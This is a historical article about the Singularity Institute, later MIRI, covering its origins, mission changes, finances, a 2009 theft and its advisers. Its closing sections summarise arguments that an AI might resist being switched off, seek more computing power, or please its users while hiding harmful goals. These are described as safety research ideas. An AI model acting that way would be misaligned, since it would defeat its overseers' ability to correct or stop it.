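# The Singularity Institute and the Singularity Movement: Members, Advisers, and Reception among Scientists

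## What the Singularity meant and who called themselves Singularitarians

The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence was the name of a small American non-profit from 2000 until January 2013, when it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Its staff and supporters expected machines to surpass human intelligence, perhaps within their own lifetimes, and wanted the result to be good for humans. They used "the Singularity" to mean the point after which machines more intelligent than people drive change. The institute had a loose following of programmers, donors and futurists, and its advisers and conference speakers included some famous people. Outsiders have often been wrong about who belonged, what the famous people endorsed and what scientists thought of the institute and its ideas.

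Some of the confusion arises because "the Singularity" has several meanings. The futurist Anders Sandberg distinguished nine overlapping theories of it, according to *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025), a study of how people argue about the long-term future of technology. Knowing three of them is enough to follow most of the arguments about the institute.

### Three predictions under one name

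Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the institute and wrote much of its early material, complained in a blog post that people kept mashing separate schools of thought into "Singularity paste". Yudkowsky (2007) distinguished a modest core claim from a strong claim in each school. He argued that the core claims support one another but the strong claims tend to conflict.

The intelligence explosion is the oldest of the schools. In 1965 I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had broken German codes alongside Alan Turing, published an article on what he called ultraintelligent machines, which would far outdo any human at every intellectual task. Because designing machines is an intellectual task, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, and humans would soon be far behind. Yudkowsky later opened a long paper with Good's article, but his own core claim is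 a little broader, since it covers anything that makes minds smarter, including devices that connect brains to computers.

Good's strong claim requires each improvement in intelligence to set off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, as each fission does in a growing nuclear chain reaction. If the average is one half, a first improvement leads to half of another, then a quarter, and so on, for a total of one extra improvement. If the average is 1.1, the fiftieth round brings more than a hundred improvements for every one at the start. His argument does not establish whether the real average is above or below one.

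Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, had a different worry. When he tried to extrapolate technology in a story, he wrote, he found himself "precipitated over an abyss", because he could not describe the doings of minds greater than his own. He published the idea in 1983 and developed it in a 1993 paper for NASA. Yudkowsky named this school the Event Horizon, after the boundary of a black hole. Its core claim is that smarter-than-human minds will make the future different in kind from anything before. Its strong claim is that nobody can predict that future at all, just as nobody can know where the chess computer Deep Blue will move without playing chess as well as it does. The example does not rule out all prediction, however, since a spectator who cannot guess any of Deep Blue's moves can still predict, with some confidence, that it will win.

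Accelerating change is the school of the inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) did the most to popularize the word. Its core claim is that advances in technology speed up further advances, so the future will bring more change than people expect from past experience. The strong claim adds that progress follows smooth curves, usually exponential ones, so a careful forecaster can date future inventions. Kurzweil knew that single technologies do not grow exponentially forever. Fisher and Severini explain that, in his account, each technology follows an S-curve, growing fast and then levelling off, but a new one takes over and climbs more steeply, so the succession as a whole stays exponential. He placed the Singularity in the mid-2040s and pictured it as a merger of human and machine intelligence. In a 2001 article quoted in Computerwoche's *QuickStudy*, he had called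 it "a rupture in the fabric of human history".

A person can accept Kurzweil's curves and still reject Good's explosion. Suppose that human engineers double the speed of processors every two years. Processors will be about a thousand times faster after twenty years and about a million times faster after forty. That growth is exponential, even though the engineers do all the design work and every doubling takes two years.

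*Singularitarian FAQ 1.0 (1.16)*, Worley's undated introduction for newcomers, describes an AI that designs a processor twice as fast as its own, moves onto it, and then designs the next in half the time. If the first design takes two years, the second takes one and the third six months. In theory, infinitely many doublings fit into four years, while human engineers who double speed every two years would manage two. The example leaves out the time it takes to build a chip factory and assumes that each doubling is no harder than the one before, so it illustrates the idea but is a poor forecast. Still, the two patterns of growth are different, and evidence for steady doubling is not evidence for runaway growth.

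Yudkowsky illustrates the conflict with Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Someone who extends it to 2099, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, contradicts the strong Event Horizon claim by making any prediction about that period. They also contradict the strong explosion claim by assuming that progress will continue at the same pace after faster minds take over the work.

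Yudkowsky's three schools are useful distinctions, but he had a stake in one of them, and the history is less tidy. On Fisher and Severini's reading, Vinge's 1993 paper relied on both constant acceleration and an intelligence explosion. It also added human competition as a further cause, because people with so much to gain would stop at nothing to get there first. Yudkowsky's own emphasis changed as well. In a text he first dated January 2000, he described Vinge's paragraph about the abyss as the heart of the idea for him, but by 2007 he was listing himself with Good.

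### The Extropians and their mailing lists

Most of the people who argued over these predictions in the 1990s were transhumanists, who hold that humans should use technology to overcome their biological limits, including ageing and death. Bostrom's *A History of Transhumanist Thought* traces the roots of transhumanism to the rational humanism of the Enlightenment, which relied on science and critical reason instead of revelation.

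The Extropians were a transhumanist group with strong libertarian leanings. Their leading figure, the philosopher Max More, kept a glossary of the many words they invented. The version he circulated (More 2001) defines an Extropian as a transhumanist who wants to live indefinitely and become more intelligent, and who affirms the written Extropian Principles. The Observer (1995) reported that the group had T-shirts, a special handshake, a greeting ("Upward and Outward!") and a habit of taking hopeful new surnames. More was born Max O'Connor, and another Extropian went by Mark Plus.

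They met on an e-mail list. The Extropy Institute, which More co-founded, launched it in 1991, according to the blog A Medley of Potpourri (2019), and More's glossary cites a message on it from November 1992. In September 1998 the list hosted a two-week debate on Vinge's idea. In *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, Hanson named everyone he had invited, including the physicist Freeman Dyson, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky and Good. The selection published by Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) contains fifteen posts by eight people, including Vinge and Yudkowsky but not Dyson or Minsky. An invitation is poor evidence of membership, so the famous names linked to the institute can't be counted as members on that basis alone.

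Yudkowsky was by then trying to separate the Singularity from Extropianism. In a December 1996 thread about a form letter, a correspondent signing as Twirlip of Greymist (1996) quoted his instruction to leave out the word "Extropian" unless it was necessary. In April 1999 he set up his own list. In *LIST: Singularitarians*, Yudkowsky (1999) reported that members of the Extropians list had complained that there was too little talk of what to do now, that nobody talking had the resources to do it, and that too many posts were bad. The new list was for people who wanted to bring about the Singularity "as fast as possible". He approved each member himself and wanted people who could offer time, brains, influence or money. He thought brains were in oversupply, so he expected to require less dedication from "any random millionaire" who might be interested.

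He also barred most discussion of philosophy, ethics and morality, and any debate about whether a given future was desirable in principle. People who wanted those discussions could go back to the Extropians. The rule was odd for a group that soon made the ethics of machines its main concern.

### A word changes hands

The word "Singularitarian" was older than Yudkowsky's list. According to the online dictionary Legost, Kurzweil credited Mark Plus with coining it in 1991. The date is plausible because More's glossary credits Plus with another coinage from June of that year. But More said in December 2001 that he had still not added "singularitarian" to the glossary, so the glossary does not independently confirm Kurzweil's account.

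"Singularitarian" first meant a person who advocated the idea that technological progress would cause a singularity in human history. Yudkowsky wanted it to mean more than that. In a later recollection, preserved in the Alignment Forum's entry on the term, he said that Plus had not done much with the word, that he had decided to build a Singularitarian movement, and that he had asked Plus for "ownership of the word" and got it.

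Yudkowsky (2000) used that ownership to change the term's meaning in *The Singularitarian Principles*. A Singularitarian now had to work towards creating a greater-than-human intelligence as well as believe that doing so was desirable. He put rough figures on this requirement: helping when a chance comes along is worth 25 per cent, looking for chances 50, and full-scale planning 80. The definition included three other principles. The Singularity must be at least a change on the scale of the species, though believers could differ about its size and form. It must be a natural event that people bring about with technology, and anyone who expected it to fulfil a religious prophecy should keep the two vocabularies apart. It must be for everybody, so a person who hoped to become the first uploaded mind and leave the rest of humanity behind was, in his terms, a posthumanist and not a Singularitarian.

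The remaining principles were descriptive, and a member could reject some of them. One was that Singularitarians do not try to suppress other people's technologies. Another was that no person or institution, including the new institute, has authority over Singularitarians. Not everyone was convinced. When members argued in September 2000 over whether to call themselves "Singularitarians" or "Singularians", John Grigg proposed "Eliezerarians". Yudkowsky (2000), in *Re: Simplify! A modest proposal*, told him to wash out his mouth with soap.

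Worley's introduction followed the new definition, under which a person can think that the Singularity will happen without being a Singularitarian. He sent readers with further questions to two mailing lists, the Extropians and SL4. SL4 is named after the highest of Yudkowsky's "shock levels", a scale of how strange a future a person can contemplate calmly. People outside the institute's circle also called themselves Singularitarians. Sandberg's directory of links, *Transhuman Page*, listed a Singularity Club that described itself as a mutual aid society for "Transtopian Singularitarians".

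Kurzweil's book then brought the word to a far larger public and gave it a looser sense. He titled a chapter "Ich bin ein Singularitarian", and by the term he meant someone who understands the Singularity and has reflected on what it implies for his or her own life. *Singularitarianism*, an entry by steven0461, Trenor and Sotala on the community blog Less Wrong, separates this usage from the early activist one, which it connects with the institute in particular. Yudkowsky suggested, perhaps as a joke, that the original activists rename themselves "elder Singularitarians". Readers therefore can't tell from the word alone whether someone joined a project, read a bestseller or only expects machines to become intelligent.

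### Friendly AI

The institute's circle differed from other enthusiasts in its concern with Friendly AI, Yudkowsky's term for a self-improving AI whose goals stay compatible with human interests. The *Lexicon of Terms*, a collection of transhumanist vocabulary, credits the term to him and dates it to 2000. The difficulty is that the AI's goals must survive as it rewrites itself. Even a kindly instruction could go wrong. Worley's example was an AI told by its makers to love its creator, which might turn the universe into copies of that creator. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to equal or exceed humans at moral reasoning, so that it could correct its makers' errors, rather than have one fixed brand of altruism written into it. He had earlier felt sure that a superintelligent mind would also be a super-ethical one, but the revised *Principles* of 2001 show him less certain that its ethics would look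 like kindness to humans. Neither he nor Worley concluded that anyone should slow down. Worley rated the danger as high for the time being, expected research to reduce it within a few years, and still wanted the Singularity as soon as possible.

### Movement, subculture and Kurzweil's public

Writers have called these people both a movement and a subculture. A movement is a group of people who act together toward a shared aim. Members of a subculture share a vocabulary, favourite books, habits and places to meet, but not necessarily an aim. The Extropians, who had their own handshake, were a subculture. Yudkowsky's 1999 list was an attempt to turn part of that subculture into a movement, and the institute gave the attempt an office and a budget. Fisher and Severini use "Singularitarian movement" much more widely, for a line of thought that runs from Vinge in the early 1980s to Kurzweil. This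 usage is reasonable in a history of ideas, but it is a poor guide to membership because most people who took up the ideas never joined anything.

Critics often confused Kurzweil's readers, the institute and Singularity University. Kurzweil's readers were a large, scattered group, and reading him committed them to nothing. The institute was a small organisation worried about the goals of self-improving machines, a worry his readers did not have to share. Singularity University, which Kurzweil founded with the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis and which opened in 2009 on a NASA site in Silicon Valley, ran courses to prepare future leaders for fast technological change. The confusion is understandable, since all three used the word "Singularity" and Kurzweil also sat for a time on the institute's board. But Kurzweil's dates could be wrong without weakening Good's argument, and problems with the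 university's courses are not evidence about the institute's research.

The evidence about the institute and its circle is uneven. The institute's tax returns and web pages record who held office and where the money went, but not what anyone believed. A name on an advisory board or conference programme shows that a person agreed to appear there, and usually little else. Surveys and eyewitness reports are better evidence of belief, though survey respondents chose to take part and reporters chose which scenes to describe. Formal assessments by outsiders are more careful than either, but each dealt with a narrow question at one date. Polls of scientists measure opinion about future machines, not about the institute. Published technical criticism is only as good as its arguments, and polemic is mainly evidence of how the group looked to people who disliked it. Scholars of religion have compared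 the group's ideas with older religious writing, but how much their comparisons prove depends heavily on what each scholar counts as a religion.

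## The institute's own records, 2000 to 2013

Eliezer Yudkowsky, then twenty, incorporated the institute in Georgia with Brian Atkins and Sabine Stoeckel on 27 July 2000. Stoeckel later took the name Atkins, and the couple supplied the early money. Issa Rice's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, which collects and quotes the organisation's filings and old web pages, takes the date from an early "about" page. The founders wrote there that all their funds came from individual donors. In April 2001 the institute announced that it had gained public charity tax status, so American donors could deduct their gifts from taxable income.

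In *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*, Yudkowsky told supporters that their money would pay for the institute's work on Friendly AI, the Singularity in general, and "seed AI", by which he meant a program designed to understand and modify itself and so keep improving. The institute had also begun to "evangelize" Friendly AI to other AI projects.

At this stage the founders meant to build a superhuman AI themselves. In July 2001 they launched a project to write a programming language, Flare, as a tool for doing so. They gave it up in 2003. That April Yudkowsky told the SL4 mailing list that the institute needed an executive director and bright programmers, and that he planned a book on rationality to attract talent.

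The institute had little money to hire anyone. *SIAI—An Examination* (Reinhart 2011) reviews its tax returns for 2002 to 2009 and finds that the grants from 2002 to 2004 went to Yudkowsky for work on AI. At the end of 2004 the institute had about $32,000.

Tyler Emerson, who specialised in non-profit management and fundraising, became executive director in March 2004. In February 2005 the institute moved from the Atlanta area to the San Francisco Bay Area, close to technology companies and people who had grown rich from them. Emerson started the Singularity Summit, which was first held at Stanford University in May 2006. Donations rose sharply that year as larger donors, including Peter Thiel, began to give, and the institute started paying its officers salaries instead of research grants.

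### Four statements of purpose

American charities state their mission on their yearly tax return, usually Form 990. The institute's returns therefore contain a dated series of mission statements, and Rice quotes four of them.

From 2000 to 2006, the institute's stated aim was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". In 2007 it changed to "developing safe, stable, and self-modifying Artificial General Intelligence". Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means a machine that can do the full range of intellectual tasks humans do. The new wording replaced Yudkowsky's term "Friendly" with plainer ones, but it still committed the institute to building a machine.

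The larger change came in 2010, when the institute's aim became to "develop the theory and particulars of safe self-improving Artificial Intelligence". It also aimed to support new research, foster a research community concerned with safe AGI, and improve humanity's chances of surviving future technology in any other way it could. It kept this wording through 2012. Under these aims, the institute could have made much progress towards its goals without ever running an AI program of its own.

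The mission statements don't include reasons for the change in wording, so the explanation has to come from the rest of the history. Part of it is that Yudkowsky lost confidence, between 2000 and 2003, that a superintelligence would be moral. If his new view was right, a capable AI with the wrong goals would be worse than no AI, and a builder would need a theory of goals before writing the code. But he held this view for years while the returns still contained the word "create", so it can't be the whole explanation.

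The institute's activities had changed too. Flare had failed, and after 2006 the institute grew through its work with people, which included the Summit, a series of interviews with researchers from 2007, a summer intern programme from 2008, and in 2009 the blog Less Wrong and a programme for visiting fellows. In October 2009 it launched The Uncertain Future, a website on which visitors could build their own probability models of coming technologies. By 2010 a mission of theory and community-building fairly described how the staff already spent their time.

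Building an AI had once been the institute's whole purpose, but by 2013 it was a last resort. The statement of that year opened with the aim "to ensure that the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive impact". Under it the institute listed research, publicity and advice, and then a fourth task: "as necessary, implement a smarter-than-human intelligence with humane, stable goals". The opening aim is unchanged in MIRI's *Form 990* (2025), its return for 2024.

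### Goertzel and OpenCog

The institute supported one serious attempt to build a general intelligence during these years. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher connected with the company Novamente, became the institute's director of research in September 2007. In July 2008 the institute and Novamente backed the founding of OpenCog, an open-source software project led by Goertzel. OpenCog worked on cognitive architectures, which are designs for combining abilities such as memory, learning and reasoning in one system. Eleven interns worked on the project that summer, funded by a Google programme that pays students to write open-source code. According to Rice, OpenCog stayed central to Goertzel's work at the institute until 2010.

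OpenCog suited the institute's 2007 mission, which included developing AGI. It fitted less well with the fear that an AI with badly chosen goals could be disastrous, because anyone, including people with no interest in safety, can copy and alter open-source code. Goertzel was less alarmed than the institute, and in October 2010 he published an essay called "The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)".

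For about three years, the institute's director of research was a man who later publicly rejected one of its leading ideas. His case counts against treating a title at the institute as proof of belief in its doctrines, as some outsiders do. His work on OpenCog there ended in the same year that the institute's mission turned towards theory. The two changes may well be connected, but the dates alone can't show whether either caused the other.

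### A small staff under Vassar

Emerson left early in 2009, and Michael Vassar introduced himself as president on the institute's blog that February. The organisation was small, and its press release for that year's Summit in New York listed Vassar himself as the contact for journalists (Singularity Institute, 2009).

The staff were running a research programme, a large conference and a visitors' programme, and they had further ideas. They discussed one in a February 2011 interview with GiveWell, which evaluates charities; Open Philanthropy (2011) hosts the transcript. Vassar wanted money for a "Persistent Problems Group", which would assemble panels of experts on widely misunderstood subjects. He had not decided whether it would belong to the institute. Several readers who discussed the idea under Reinhart's review could not see what it had to do with AI. One asked whether such a group would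 make better sense of the scientific literature than ordinary survey papers already did.

The staff produced research. Reinhart's list for 2009 includes conference papers on arms control and intelligence explosions, on machine ethics, and on the mathematics of expected utility for an idealised AI. Most items on the list are conference papers and talks, and several of the talks were at the institute's own Summit.

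### Income and spending

The returns are the best evidence of how fast the institute grew. *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*, a page in the news organisation ProPublica's database of charities, lists figures extracted from them from 2010 onwards. The table gives these figures in thousands of dollars. "Pay" is executive compensation plus all other salaries.

| | 2010 | 2011 | 2012 | 2013 |
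|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total income | 915 | 946 | 1,634 | 1,722 |
| Gifts | 756 | 664 | 1,006 | 1,329 |
| Programme income | 159 | 282 | 295 | 1 |
| Sales of assets | 0 | 0 | 332 | 366 |
| Total spending | 645 | 956 | 1,314 | 702 |
| Pay | 201 | 321 | 428 | 301 |
| Net assets at year end | 440 | 430 | 752 | 1,778 |

These extracts do not give staff numbers, but pay is a rough guide to staff size. In 2010 all pay went to executives. By 2012 the institute was also paying $189,000 to other employees, and total pay had more than doubled since 2010. Total pay then fell in 2013.

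Reinhart is the most useful guide to the years before 2010. When he began his research, he had no connection with the institute and had never given it money. The research persuaded him to donate, and he admitted that his new opinion would show in his writing, so his figures are more useful than his praise. He found a surplus in every year from 2002 to 2009 except 2008, when the institute seemed to be spending what it had saved in 2007. It depended heavily on a few donors, three of whom gave a combined $323,000 in 2007. Reinhart wrote that he "must have been out to lunch" to have expected a broad base of small donations.

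He also found bookkeeping errors. The 2006 return opens with a balance about $70,000 lower than the 2005 figures imply. Reinhart traced the difference to programme expenses of about that amount, which one part of the 2005 return had apparently left out. Later returns agree with one another, and he concluded that no money was missing.

The Summit accounted for nearly all of the programme income in this period. It was free until 2008, when the institute began to charge for registration and take sponsorship. The 2007 meeting cost about $102,000. According to Reinhart, the event first made a profit in 2010. Programme income rose to 30 per cent of all income in 2011, but most of it went on staging the conference, which left little for research.

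### The theft

Late in 2009 an intern who had joined in September noticed discrepancies in the accounts. The institute reported a loss of assets on its return for that year. An earlier draft of Reinhart's review, *SIAI Fundraising*, quotes the return's description, "Misappropriation of assets, by a contractor", and gives the sum as $118,802. The finished review gives $118,803, probably because of rounding. An early report of the case put the loss at only $51,000, so the institute seems to have discovered the full amount in stages.

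The theft cost the institute about two fifths of its reserves. Subtracting the 2010 surplus from the net assets at the end of that year leaves about $170,000 for the end of 2009. Without the theft, the institute would have had nearly $290,000.

People who knew the institute's affairs said in comments on both versions of the review that the contractor's job had required access to the accounts, and that nobody had been checking that access closely enough. Afterwards, they said, only the president and the chief operating officer could move money. Board members could watch the accounts online and reviewed the transactions at monthly meetings. In spring 2011 a criminal case was still under way and most of the money was still missing. Rice, citing a July 2012 reply from the institute to its critics, reports that the institute eventually recovered some of the money through legal action.

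One commenter called it "totally embarrassing" that an organisation devoted to saving humanity had fallen victim to such a common crime. Another asked why skill with one kind of risk should protect anyone against a different kind. The second commenter has a point, since weak financial controls have no bearing on whether an intelligence explosion is possible. But the theft was relevant to donors, who had to judge the people as well as the ideas, because it showed that a group asking for trust with a very dangerous technology had been careless with its bank account.

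### The plan of 2011

Luke Muehlhauser arrived as an intern in April 2011 and was executive director by November. He later recalled that as an intern he had felt uncomfortable asking people to donate, because "I could see it from the inside and it wasn't pretty". He was explaining why he had reformed the institute, so he had some reason to make the earlier years look bad, but the theft and the loose collection of projects suggest that his account was largely accurate.

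The Singularity Institute's strategic plan, published that year, gave its purpose as making sure that the powerful effects of advanced machine intelligence benefit society. It proposed to advance research and to build a broad community that could help, both of which were already aims in the 2010 mission statement. The plan added near-term strategies for reaching these aims, which the institute needed because it was small and had too many projects.

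The plan also promoted the institute, claiming that its research and academic outreach had "set the agenda" for making advanced AI beneficial. To show that the subject mattered, the plan quoted the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, who had written in the New York Times in 2010 that these ideas were "guiding principles, not just amusements" for many influential technologists. Lanier was a critic of the movement and meant the remark as a warning. It is decent evidence that people in Silicon Valley took the ideas seriously, but it doesn't support the claim about the institute's research.

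Muehlhauser was more candid when he answered supporters' questions in December 2011 and January 2012. According to Rice's summary, he wanted the institute to move from promoting the Singularity in general to working on the theory of safe AI. He conceded that the field was speculative, that top researchers were hard to attract, and that there were no empirical milestones for measuring progress. The lack of milestones was a serious problem for donors, who could not judge the institute's year as they might judge a charity's by counting the mosquito nets it had handed out.

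Over the next year the institute narrowed its work. It had been running "boot camps" to teach people to reason better, and in its progress report for April 2012 it announced that a separate body, the Center for Applied Rationality, would develop such training. That May GiveWell's co-founder published a long criticism of the institute. In November the institute held a week-long workshop on logic, probability and reflection, where researchers worked on how an AI could reason reliably under uncertainty. The earliest outside accountant's report listed in MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* covers 2012.

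### The sale and the new name

The Summit was the institute's largest remaining distraction. In December 2012 the institute sold it to Singularity University, together with the name "Singularity Institute" and a web domain. The buyer was much better connected, and Google and NASA had backed it at its launch, according to the Lifeboat Foundation's *The Singularity University is launched!* (2009). The announcement is promotional, and Kurzweil sat on the foundation's advisory board, but the backers are not in dispute.

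Rice dates the acquisition to 6 December, while Singularity University's press release is dated 9 December. The institute kept using its old name for several weeks. Its *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012), sent on 19 December, announced a paper on predictions about AI that one of the institute's researchers had co-written. The online copy now has a note that the findings rest on an error in the data.

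On 30 January 2013 the organisation announced that it had become the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI's page of financial documents dates the change to February, probably because the new website went up then. The institute needed a new name because it had sold the old one. The new name also suited Muehlhauser's strategy, since it added "research" and dropped "Singularity", a word the institute had shared with Kurzweil's bestseller and Singularity University.

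Some supporters, including Joshua Fox, welcomed the sale because the staff could now concentrate on research. Others feared that the university's many other subjects would weaken the Summit's emphasis on the long-term future. Michael Anissimov, who had handled the institute's media relations, left in January 2013, which is consistent with a turn away from publicity.

The institute's finances reflect the change of direction. Programme income fell from $295,000 in 2012 to about $1,000 in 2013, and spending fell by almost half. Gifts rose by about a third over the same year, so donors evidently did not need a conference to keep giving. In 2011 Reinhart had warned that the institute could not cover a year of its spending from reserves. At the end of 2013 its reserves could cover two and a half years of spending at the new, lower rate.

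The same returns do not establish the price of the Summit. The institute recorded $332,000 from sales of assets in 2012 and $366,000 in 2013, after nothing in the two years before. The timing fits a sale in December 2012 with payment in instalments, but the money could also have come from selling shares or other property given by donors. MIRI reported similar sums under this heading in 2023 and 2024, long after it had sold the Summit. The price could therefore be anything up to about $700,000. Without the proceeds from asset sales, the institute would have ended 2012 with a small loss.

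The institute grew out of a mailing list for hastening the Singularity. It turned to policy and public communication in 2023 and, according to Rice's summary of its strategy, now campaigns to halt the development of frontier AI worldwide. In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, its president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which they predict that superhuman AI built with current methods would kill everyone.

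### What the records leave out

The returns are easy to misread, even on money. In the first version of his review, Reinhart wrote that Yudkowsky had received an extra $83,934 in 2009 for finishing a long series of essays on Less Wrong. One past donor called this the worst thing they had ever learned about the institute. Yudkowsky replied that he had received only his ordinary salary, and Reinhart found that he had counted some money twice, because the return lists pay by officer and expenses by project. The salary on the return, $95,550, was also misleading. Yudkowsky explained that it covered thirteen months because the payroll company had paid him for January 2010 a month early.

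The returns also do not show what the researchers were doing. Reinhart asked the institute to itemise its programme spending and to tell donors from time to time what Yudkowsky and his colleagues were working on. A return can show how much a charity spent on research, but only people who understand the research can judge its quality.

Payroll figures also leave out unpaid workers. The institute had a volunteer coordinator as early as 2002, and Anissimov had volunteered for two years before he became its advocacy director in 2004. Vassar gave up the presidency in 2012 to start a medical company, but the return for 2014 still lists him as an unpaid director.

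The largest gap concerns the well-known people around the institute. In the transcript of a February 2011 interview, hosted by Open Philanthropy, GiveWell's interviewer told the staff that many impressive people had loose connections with the institute, for instance as speakers at the Summit, but "few explicitly endorse your mission and capability to follow through on it". The staff answered that he might not know of everyone who did.

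## Directors, advisers, donors and conference speakers

GiveWell's interviewer was right that a loose connection is not an endorsement. The directors of an American charity approve its budget, appoint its officers and are legally responsible for how it uses its money. Its employees do the work. An adviser lets the charity use their name and may take an occasional phone call, but has no vote and need not attend meetings. A donor gives money, and a conference speaker gives a talk, which may criticize the hosts.

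The institute itself blurred the differences between these ties. The Singularity Institute's *February 2008 Update* (2008), a newsletter for supporters, ran items on one director, three advisers and several members of staff under the heading "Leadership news", without distinguishing between them. It reported that Ray Kurzweil had given the keynote at a conference for game developers and that the gerontologist Aubrey de Grey had "held his own" on *The Colbert Report*, a satirical television show, though neither man had done these things for the institute.

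The table below sorts eight well-known associates by their ties to the institute. It draws on the institute's announcements, Rice's timeline, the speaker lists of the Singularity Summits, and Wikipedia's *Singularity Institute* entry, as a blogger copied it in April 2011. "At least" marks the latest list that still includes the name, since advisers seldom announce that they have left. A blank means only that these lists do not include the tie.

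| | Director | Staff | Adviser | Donor | Summit speaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ray Kurzweil | 2007 to about 2010 | | from 2004 | | every year, 2006–2012 |
| Peter Thiel | | | February 2006 to at least April 2011 | from 2005–06 | 2006, 2007, 2009, 2011 |
| Nick Bostrom | | | 2004 to at least April 2011 | | 2006 |
| Aubrey de Grey | | | by January 2008 to at least April 2011 | | 2009 |
| Christine Peterson | | | by January 2008 to at least April 2011 | | 2006, 2007 |
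| Max Tegmark | | | from March 2010 | | 2011 |
| Jaan Tallinn | | | | from 2010–11 | 2011, 2012 |
| Ben Goertzel | | September 2007 to 2010 | | | 2007–2010 |

Goertzel worked as director of research but did not sit on the board of directors. Kurzweil was therefore the only one of the eight who was legally a director, and he may not have known that he was on the board.

### Kurzweil on the board

Kurzweil became an adviser in 2004 and a director in 2007. *A Little Friendly Cooperative Competition* (2007), a post on the life-extension blog Fight Aging!, reported his appointment among "a slew of new faces in new positions". At the start of 2008 he served on the board with Tyler Emerson, Brian and Sabine Atkins, and Michael Raimondi.

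The end of his term is harder to date. Most sources give 2010, but Wikipedia still listed him as a director in April 2011. Tax returns would normally show when he left, but the extracts in ProPublica's database name no directors before 2014, when he was no longer on the board.

Someone who joined the institute later and had looked at the board's minutes concluded that Emerson and Kurzweil had misunderstood each other, that Kurzweil did not know he was a director for most of the time he was one, and that he attended at most one meeting. This account is informal and second-hand, but it embarrasses the institute, and a person on the institute's side had no obvious reason to make it up. If it is right, Kurzweil's directorship is no evidence that he supervised the institute or approved of its research plans.

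The institute had good reasons to associate itself with Kurzweil. *The smartest (or the nuttiest) futurist on earth* (O'Keefe, 2007), a Fortune profile published in May 2007, reported that Bill Gates had twice invited him to dinner to ask about the future of technology. Kurzweil also praised the institute's conferences. After the first two, he said in *Singularity Summit 2008 open for registration* (2008) that they were improving every year as the Singularity approached. The institute reused the remark in its 2009 press release.

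Kurzweil thought that advanced technology was dangerous. When he joined another advisory board, that of the Foresight Institute, which promotes nanotechnology and tries to prepare for it, he commended its work on how to foster the promise of new technologies "while avoiding their peril", according to Foresight's *Kurzweil, Gilmore join Foresight Board of Advisors*. But his remedy for AI was different from the Singularity Institute's. In *The Singularity Is Near* he argued that no purely technical safeguard could hold, because a greater intelligence would find a way around measures designed by a lesser one. He relied instead on gradual development in an open market, where many firms would build AI in small steps, customers would accept or reject each step, and the machines would come to reflect the values of the society that made them.

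Yudkowsky answered this kind of view by arguing that a machine's usefulness is a poor guide to its goals. A system with bad goals could please its customers for as long as it needed them. By this reasoning, the market would test AI thoroughly while it was weak but stop testing it just when the results began to matter. Kurzweil, the institute's best-known supporter, therefore agreed with it that there was a danger, but he did not think anyone needed a theory of Friendly AI to deal with it, and the need for such a theory was the institute's main reason for existing.

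### The advisory board

In January 2008 the institute had eight advisers. Four worked in artificial intelligence: Peter Cheeseman at NASA's Ames Research Center, Neil Jacobstein at Teknowledge, Stephen Omohundro at Self-Aware Systems, and Barney Pell at the search company Powerset. The others were Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford; de Grey; Christine Peterson, co-founder of the Foresight Institute; and Peter Thiel, an investor and co-founder of PayPal.

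In 2011, Wikipedia's editors chose the philosopher Bostrom, the gerontologist de Grey, the investor Thiel and the nanotechnology advocate Peterson as examples of the advisers. The choice is understandable, since readers had heard of them, but anyone who knew the board only from Wikipedia might reasonably have wondered whether it included any computer scientists.

The Lifeboat Foundation, a group concerned with dangerous technologies, had a scientific advisory board that overlapped with the institute's. In *Lifeboat Foundation* (2006), a blogger at Monash University described accepting an invitation to join the board, attracted by the "good company", which included Kurzweil, de Grey, several science-fiction writers and at least a couple of Nobel laureates. The blogger professed to feel humbled. There is nothing wrong with this, but a board can become impressive because each famous name makes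 the next person more willing to join, whether or not any of them has examined the organisation's work.

The overlap also means that adding the lists together would count some eminent supporters more than once. Kurzweil sat on the boards of the institute, Foresight and Lifeboat, and de Grey sat on two of the three.

An adviser's listing shows that a person with a reputation to lose was willing to have their name printed beside the word "Singularity", which many academics would have refused. It does not prove that the person thought an intelligence explosion likely, accepted Yudkowsky's account of Friendly AI, or believed that the institute could do anything useful about either. Some admirers inferred such beliefs anyway. In 2010, after the cosmologist Max Tegmark joined the advisory board, one admirer wrote that Bostrom, by sitting on it, had in effect declared himself a Singularitarian.

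Bostrom was the adviser whose published views came closest to the institute's. His 2003 paper "Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence" argued that a superintelligence might become powerful enough to shape the future according to whatever goals it had. A machine whose top goal was to make paperclips could turn the Earth, and then more of space, into paperclip factories. Bostrom therefore argued that builders should give the machine a friendly top goal. Such a machine would have no reason to get rid of its friendliness, since doing so would defeat the goal it already had. Because a superintelligence could also protect humanity from other dangers, such as misused nanotechnology, he thought it might be best to build one soon, though with great care.

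Bostrom also co-edited *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), to which Yudkowsky contributed. But he ran his own institute at Oxford and spoke at only one of the seven Summits.

Omohundro reached a position close to the institute's through a technical argument. In "The Basic AI Drives", a paper for a 2008 conference on AGI in Memphis, he argued that systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same things. A machine built to win at chess cannot win if somebody switches it off, so it has a reason to resist. It can also play better with more computing power, so it has a reason to acquire more. A designer would have to take deliberate steps to counter these tendencies. The institute shared the paper's concern that machines could be dangerous even if nobody had built them to be hostile.

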